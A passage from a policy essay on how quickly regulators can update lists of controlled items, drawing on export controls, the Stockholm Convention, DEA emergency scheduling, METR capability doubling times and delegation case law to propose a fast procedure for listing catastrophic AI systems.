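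In November 2018 the Commerce Department published 14 broad categories for comment, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It never turned them into one finished list, but added technologies a few at a time, often after agreeing on them with other countries. In May 2019, for example, it controlled five technologies that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group, had adopted the previous December. In 2022 it stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" because the sorting had caused delay. It introduced controls on quantum computers in September 2024, nearly six years after naming the field.

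There were decent reasons to go slowly. If a company in another country sells the same product, an American control makes American firms lose customers without keeping the product from anyone. Waiting for allies makes a control more effective. This argument is weaker for a domestic carve-out, because a regulator can stop a dangerous model at home even if other governments do nothing, although a foreign copy would still be a problem.

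The department had a quicker tool, which it used in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. It put the software in a temporary category, and companies immediately needed a licence to export it to any country except Canada. An item normally stays in this category for one year, but the department can renew the classification twice while it asks other countries to adopt the same control. It renewed the software's classification in 2021 and 2022.

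The entry covered only software designed to train a neural network to find objects in satellite images, and only if the software had four listed features. One was a graphical interface in which the user could mark objects such as houses or vehicles, so the entry would not have covered a program that did the same job from typed commands. Such narrow wording limits the damage if a hasty entry turns out to be a mistake, but it also makes it easy to redesign software to avoid the entry.

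### Three to eleven years for a chemical

The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts chemicals that persist in the environment for years and build up in animals and people. Any member government can nominate a chemical for listing. An expert committee checks whether it meets the basic criteria, writes a profile of its risks, and then studies the options for controlling it. The full conference of governments decides whether to list it.

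| Chemical | Nominated | Listed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight | 2020 | 2023 | 3 |
| PFOA, formerly used in making non-stick coatings | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| PFHxS, used in firefighting foam | 2017 | 2022 | 5 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, used in metalworking and plastics | 2006 | 2017 | 11 |

The committee usually meets once a year and the conference every two years, so the procedure takes about three years even without delays. The pandemic delayed the conference that listed PFHxS. For the chlorinated paraffins, the experts disagreed for years about whether the evidence of risk was strong enough. Governments normally get another year before a listing binds them, and any government can opt out.

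Under the treaty, the committee can't stop a nomination merely because the science is uncertain. This is a good rule for AI too, as long as officials can remove an entry when better evidence arrives. Most of the delay comes from the schedule of meetings, which a national regulator with full-time staff needn't copy. Delay also matters less for chemicals. UV-328 didn't change between 2020 and 2023, but an AI system can become far more capable in three years.

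### Counting the doublings

A simple ratio expresses the difference:

doublings before coverage = lag in months ÷ doubling time in months

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a suitable doubling time. It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. From this it estimates the length of task that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR estimated that this length had doubled about every 131 days, or 4.3 months, among leading models released since 2023. Its first estimate of the doubling time, published in March 2025 and covering models released since 2019, was about seven months.

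Four of the delays in the table come from outside AI law: the notice before an emergency drug order, the listing of the novichok nerve agents after the Salisbury attack, the listing of UV-328, and the quantum controls. For these, the figures show how far AI would advance during a delay of the same length.

| Delay | Months | Doublings at 4.3 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before an emergency drug order | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
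| Longest period for objecting to a new use in Annex III | 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Nudification ban, from scandal to application | 11 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Novichoks, from attack to listing in effect | 27 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| UV-328, from nomination to listing | 36 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| Quantum computers, from first notice to control | 70 | 16.3 | 10.0 |

If the length of task that AI agents can manage doubled 2.6 times between a scandal and the resulting ban, an agent that could manage one-hour tasks when the scandal broke would have successors that could manage six-hour tasks when the ban took effect. A list entry based on what systems could do at the time of the scandal might then be badly out of date the day it first applied.

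The ratio is most useful for the vulnerability finder, because METR's tasks are mostly about software. It is of little use for virology and none for climate planning. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and an attacker may need an agent that succeeds far more than half the time. The danger from a system also doesn't necessarily double when the length of the tasks it can complete does.

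Suppose, though, that the danger did grow in step. Let *r* be the risk per month at the start, *L* the lag and *D* the doubling time. The total risk before coverage is then

*r* × (*D* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*L*/*D*) − 1)

With a lag of 11 months and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the total risk comes to about 30*r*. If the risk had stayed constant, it would have been 11*r*. Halving the lag to 5.5 months reduces the total to about 9*r*, a cut of roughly 70 per cent, because most of the danger comes in the last months, when the systems are most capable. On these assumptions, a regulator should try hard to shorten the lag even if it can save only a few months.

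### Faster procedures and their mistakes

**Emergency listing.** American drug law lets the attorney general, acting through the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), put a substance in Schedule I if this is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The ordinary procedure requires a scientific evaluation by the health department, an assessment of eight factors and a chance for a hearing. In an emergency, the DEA considers only three of the factors, which cover how people abuse the substance and the risk to public health, and gives 30 days' notice. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year.

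Quick decisions can put harmless substances on the list. In 1985 the DEA used the power on two relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl. Tests later found them essentially inactive, and the DEA let the order lapse in 1986. Both names stayed in the federal rulebook until 2010, so a careful chemist could have avoided them needlessly for more than 23 years.

The notice period can prevent some mistakes. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people take for pain. After protests from users and members of Congress, it withdrew the plan in October. That decision is debatable, but the DEA at least heard the objections before the ban began. An AI regulator could shorten the notice to two weeks and still keep some of this benefit.

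**Expiry dates.** A time limit is supposed to make officials gather evidence and decide. It worked for the two inactive drugs, when an emergency order lasted only one year and could be extended by six months. But Congress repeatedly extended the DEA's 2018 order on the wider class of fentanyl-related substances, then made the control permanent although scientists still hadn't studied most of the class. A control can also expire while the hazard remains, as the American ban on assault weapons did in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it.

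For a catastrophic hazard, an accidental lapse is usually worse than an unnecessary renewal. The drafter could let a temporary entry continue for a few months if the regulator misses its deadline, and require the agency's head to explain the delay publicly.

**Expert alerts.** Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or should be classified as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can then investigate or classify the model. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the panel is active and that its chair and vice-chair met the AI Board, which represents the national governments, in November.

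The panel may notice a danger long before the next annual review, but its alerts don't bind the Commission, and they cover only general-purpose models, so its scientists couldn't use one to report the virology model. If the scientists raise alerts too readily, officials will start to ignore them, and if they work with the companies concerned, they may stay quiet. Publishing every alert with the regulator's reply would help outsiders notice both problems, although the scientists would have to leave out any detail that would help an attacker.

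### How much legislators may delegate

All these procedures let officials extend a law that legislators wrote, but constitutions limit how far they can extend it. Under a long line of American cases, Congress may delegate power to officials if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow.

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a stimulant called Euphoria, which the DEA had listed under its emergency power. They argued that Congress had unlawfully let the attorney general decide what counts as a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld their convictions. It found that the law restricted the attorney general enough by requiring an imminent hazard and specifying factors that officials must consider. It didn't decide whether Congress must give more specific guidance in criminal cases than in others, because this law was specific enough either way. Congress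 had barred direct court challenges to emergency orders, but the Court noted that defendants could still contest an order at trial.

The Court took a similar view in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission collects contributions from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services for poor and rural customers. Congress had told it to collect a "sufficient" amount. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this word set both a minimum and a maximum, and that Congress had described clearly enough what the money was for. The majority added that Congress must give more guidance when it hands over more power. The three dissenters would have struck down the scheme.

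A statute that requires a regulator to list AI systems able to raise the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths by 1 in 100,000 gives more guidance than either of these laws did, so it would very probably survive a legal challenge. A statute that only required the regulator to list "any system with catastrophic potential" would be more vulnerable, especially if developers could go to prison for ignoring the list.

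American legislators can't copy the EU's power to object. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress cancel an official's decision. To reverse a listing, both chambers would have to pass a measure and send it to the president, who could veto it. American drafters who want to check the regulator have to rely more on courts, consultation and expiry dates.

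In the EU, by contrast, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of a subject for legislation, and the Commission may change only the rest. In 2012 the Court of Justice applied this principle to annul rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders. Officials had made the rules, which let border guards stop and search ships and take the people on board to another country. The court held that the rules involved political choices and affected fundamental rights, so legislators had to make them.

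This helps explain why the Commission can add a use to Annex III but not an area. Legislators might have been able to let it add areas too, if they had written a test strict enough to leave no important political choice. For a catastrophic carve-out, legislators should at least set the harm threshold and the acceptable probability themselves. Adding a virus to a schedule of forty looks much more like a detail.

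### A procedure for the schedule

The combined draft already has one fast device, since the regulator can notify the developer of an unlisted system that it meets the harm test. But a letter covers only one system, and other developers may be building similar ones. The following illustration lets the regulator turn what it learns into a new entry:

*1. The regulator may add a temporary entry to the schedule if it publishes evidence that systems of the kind described are likely to meet the harm test. The entry takes effect 14 days after publication and lasts 12 months.*

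*2. Within nine months, after inviting comments, the regulator must make the entry permanent, narrow it or remove it. If it misses this deadline, the entry continues for no more than six months beyond its expiry date.*

*3. A panel of independent scientists may propose an entry at any time. The regulator must reply in public within 30 days.*

*4. Only the legislature may change the number of deaths, the amount of damage or the probability in the harm test.*

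Suppose a laboratory discovers that models trained on unlisted bat viruses can identify changes that would let one of the viruses infect people. The sample biology entry does not cover these models, because none of the viruses is in the schedule. The regulator could add the viruses in two weeks, about a tenth of the doubling time at METR's faster rate. A vaccine company that used the same data for a harmless purpose would have to prove it, and might lose several months of work before the regulator accepted its evidence. That is a real drawback, but the regulator would have nine months to narrow the entry.

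The entry for the vulnerability finder needs a different kind of update. It names a capability, which stays relevant as models improve, but ordinary security tools may eventually gain the same capability and defenders may learn to stop the attacks. The regulator should then remove the entry or raise its threshold. It should review old entries as seriously as it considers new ones, because an annual review that only added entries would steadily shrink the safe harbour.

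The climate planner would probably stay off the list for now. The scientists could propose an entry, but the regulator would struggle to show that such planners would likely meet the harm test, because nobody has used one. The regulator's public reply would still be useful, since it would have to state what evidence was missing. If a government later ordered the aircraft, the regulator would know which simulations to ask for first.
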